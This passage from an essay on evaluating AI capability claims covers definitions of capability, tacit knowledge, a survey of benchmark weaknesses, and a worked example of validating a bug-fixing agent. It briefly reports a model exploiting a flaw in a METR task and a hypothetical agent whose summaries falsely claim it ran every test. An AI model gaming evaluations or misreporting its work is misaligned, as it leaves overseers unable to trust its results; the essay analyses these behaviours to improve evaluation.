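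A related bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a successful method, such as Claude's way of adding, because people don't use it.

### What would the model do if it tried?

Allowing for obstacles makes it harder to define capability. According to Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and set of tools, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

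We can say that a model is trying to add 23 and 34, without assuming that it has intentions, if adding is the best explanation of its output. To check this, we can change something that matters, such as replacing 23 with 24, and see whether the answer changes. We can also change something that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of "+", and see whether the answer stays the same. If a prompt tells a model to answer "57" to every question, the model will be right about 23 + 34, but it will also answer "57" to 24 + 34.

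This definition handles refusals well. When Claude Opus 4.6 refused the scrambled mathematics problems, it wasn't trying to solve them, so its refusals don't count against it.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. When the model exploited a flaw in a METR task, it was not trying to do the task as intended, so Harding and Sharadin's method would discard the attempt. That leads to METR's estimate of 71 hours, which could be far too high, as an invented example shows:

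- Out of 100 tasks, a model honestly solves 50, fails 10 and cheats on 40.
- If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 50%.
- Without those attempts, it is 50 out of 60, or 83%.
- If the model would have solved 10 of the 40 honestly, its true success rate is 60%.

The 83% is too high because the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do. Harding and Sharadin recognise that a result is less reliable when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks. Their definition helps here mainly by making clear that METR would need to find out how the model does when it can't cheat.

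Harding and Sharadin also discuss a possible counterexample, a model trained so well that no prompt could ever get it to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most of us would say that the training had removed the ability. They could solve this by requiring the model to have some real chance of producing an output that would count as doing the task.

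*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a quite different definition, under which a task is feasible for a model if its chance of success is above zero by a sufficient margin. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 30 attempts 96% of the time. That may be enough for a mathematician if a computer can check every proof, but it is little use to a patient who receives 30 different diagnoses. The margin also has to be above the guessing rate, or a model that picks at random among four answers will count as capable.

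These definitions suit different purposes, and a claim can work with either if it states how often the model succeeds, in how many attempts, and who or what picks out the right answer.

### Does an ability have to be reportable?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished *knowing how* to do something from *knowing that* something is true. A witty person knows how to make good jokes but may be unable to explain how to make them. Ryle also argued that intelligent action can't always depend on first thinking of a rule. Thinking of the right rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, so doing it intelligently would require first thinking of another rule, and so on forever.

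If Ryle is right, someone's failure to describe an ability is not in itself a reason to deny that they have it. Some philosophers reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who can ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride. But they can allow that she knows that way of moving only as "like *this*", so their view doesn't require a description either.

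In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that children often master a task before they can use what they know for anything else. Later they reorganise that knowledge into a form that other parts of the mind can use, and eventually they can put it into words. If she is right, an ability that someone can't report may also be harder to use in new ways.

DF seems to fit this idea, because she could use a block's width for an immediate grasp but for little else.

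Grammar is a counterexample because it is knowledge that people can use very flexibly without being able to report much of it. Speakers can't state many of the rules they follow, as Chomsky noted, but they use the same rules to speak, listen and make up new sentences. The models that defined literary terms and then misapplied them had the opposite problem.

If a system passes a test but can't correctly explain how, that is a reason to test whether the ability transfers to other tasks, and the results of those tests should decide whether to narrow the claim. But when explaining is part of the job, failing to explain is enough reason to narrow it. A model that fixes a program but can't explain the change may be fine for someone working alone, but not for a teacher who wants it to help students.

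### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Many published claims about capabilities rest on benchmarks whose makers did not check the points above. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences for new benchmarks that tested language models. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini left 522 papers. A team of 29 experts then kept and reviewed 445 of them, nearly all of which had at least one weakness. These are some of the results:

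| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Required a specific output format, at least in part | 21.1% |
| Gave evidence that they measured what they claimed to | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

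Even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions were contested. If the makers of two benchmarks define "harmlessness" differently, the benchmarks can give conflicting results for the same model without either result being wrong.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The survey also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. But modest disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain why so few papers reported any uncertainty.

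Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who create benchmarks:

1. Define the ability and say what it excludes.
2. Measure only that ability, and test skills such as formatting separately.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
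7. Examine what kinds of mistakes models make.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

Examining mistakes is especially useful when results conflict. Bean and colleagues cite a study by Phuong and colleagues, who ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave. The models could do the tasks but probably wouldn't on any one attempt. A single score would have hidden this, and people might have argued about whether the models had the ability when the problem was how rarely they showed it.

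### From a score to a claim

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, proposed in 1992 that people should defend a conclusion drawn from a test score as they would an argument. They should write down every step between the score and the conclusion, then look for evidence for each one. Good evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another.

Suppose a company is considering an agent that fixed 400 of the 500 bugs in a public benchmark, which come from 12 well-known software projects. To conclude that it can let the agent repair its own software unsupervised, the company has to assume that:

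- the benchmark's tests accept correct repairs and reject wrong ones;
- the agent would do as well on other bugs of the same kind;
- the company's bugs are of that kind;
- staff will find out in time when a repair is wrong.

An audit of the benchmark can test the first assumption. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, and the result was unfavourable. A margin of error addresses the second assumption. For a score of 400 out of 500, it is about 3.5 percentage points either way, but only if the bugs are like a random sample. Bugs from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Neither kind of evidence covers the company's own software.

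The company therefore gives the agent 100 bugs from private code that could not have been in its training data. Suppose it fixes only 45. A drop from 80% to 45% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the private bugs may be harder. To find out, the company could time programmers on a sample from each set. It should also check that the agent could run the software and its tests in both cases. If the agent couldn't run the private software, the company should fix that and repeat the trial with new bugs.

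If the agent then does well, the two results no longer conflict, and the claim needs only the added condition that the agent can run the software. If it still does badly on bugs of equal difficulty, the company has to narrow the claim to the public projects, but it still won't know why the results differ. The agent may have memorised some of the repairs, or it may know the public projects well and struggle with unfamiliar code.

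Suppose instead that the system fixes 78 of the 100 private bugs. The margin of error is about 8 points, so this is no sign that it does worse on them. The company can extend the claim to its own code, but only for bugs like those in the trial, not for a different task such as designing a new program.

Finally, the company reads the agent's summaries of those 100 repairs. In every summary, the agent states that it ran every test after making its changes, but according to the records it did so only 60 times. The 78 repairs still work, so the claim about fixing bugs stands. But the company no longer has a reason to trust the summaries, so it can no longer justify letting the agent work unsupervised.

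| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The benchmark score alone | "In this harness, with one attempt each, the agent's changes passed the tests for 80% of these 500 public bugs." |
| Failed transfer test, with equal difficulty and tools | "It fixes most bugs in these public projects but fewer than half of similar ones in our private code." |
| Passed transfer test | "It fixes roughly four in five bugs of this kind in these public projects and in our private code." |
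| Passed transfer test and wrong self-report | "It fixes roughly four in five bugs of this kind, but someone must check independently which tests it ran." |

Evaluators sometimes publish claims this careful. For example, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. A headline saying that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 11-hour programming tasks would have used one of METR's numbers but left out the 50% success rate, how METR treated cheating, and the wide margin of error.
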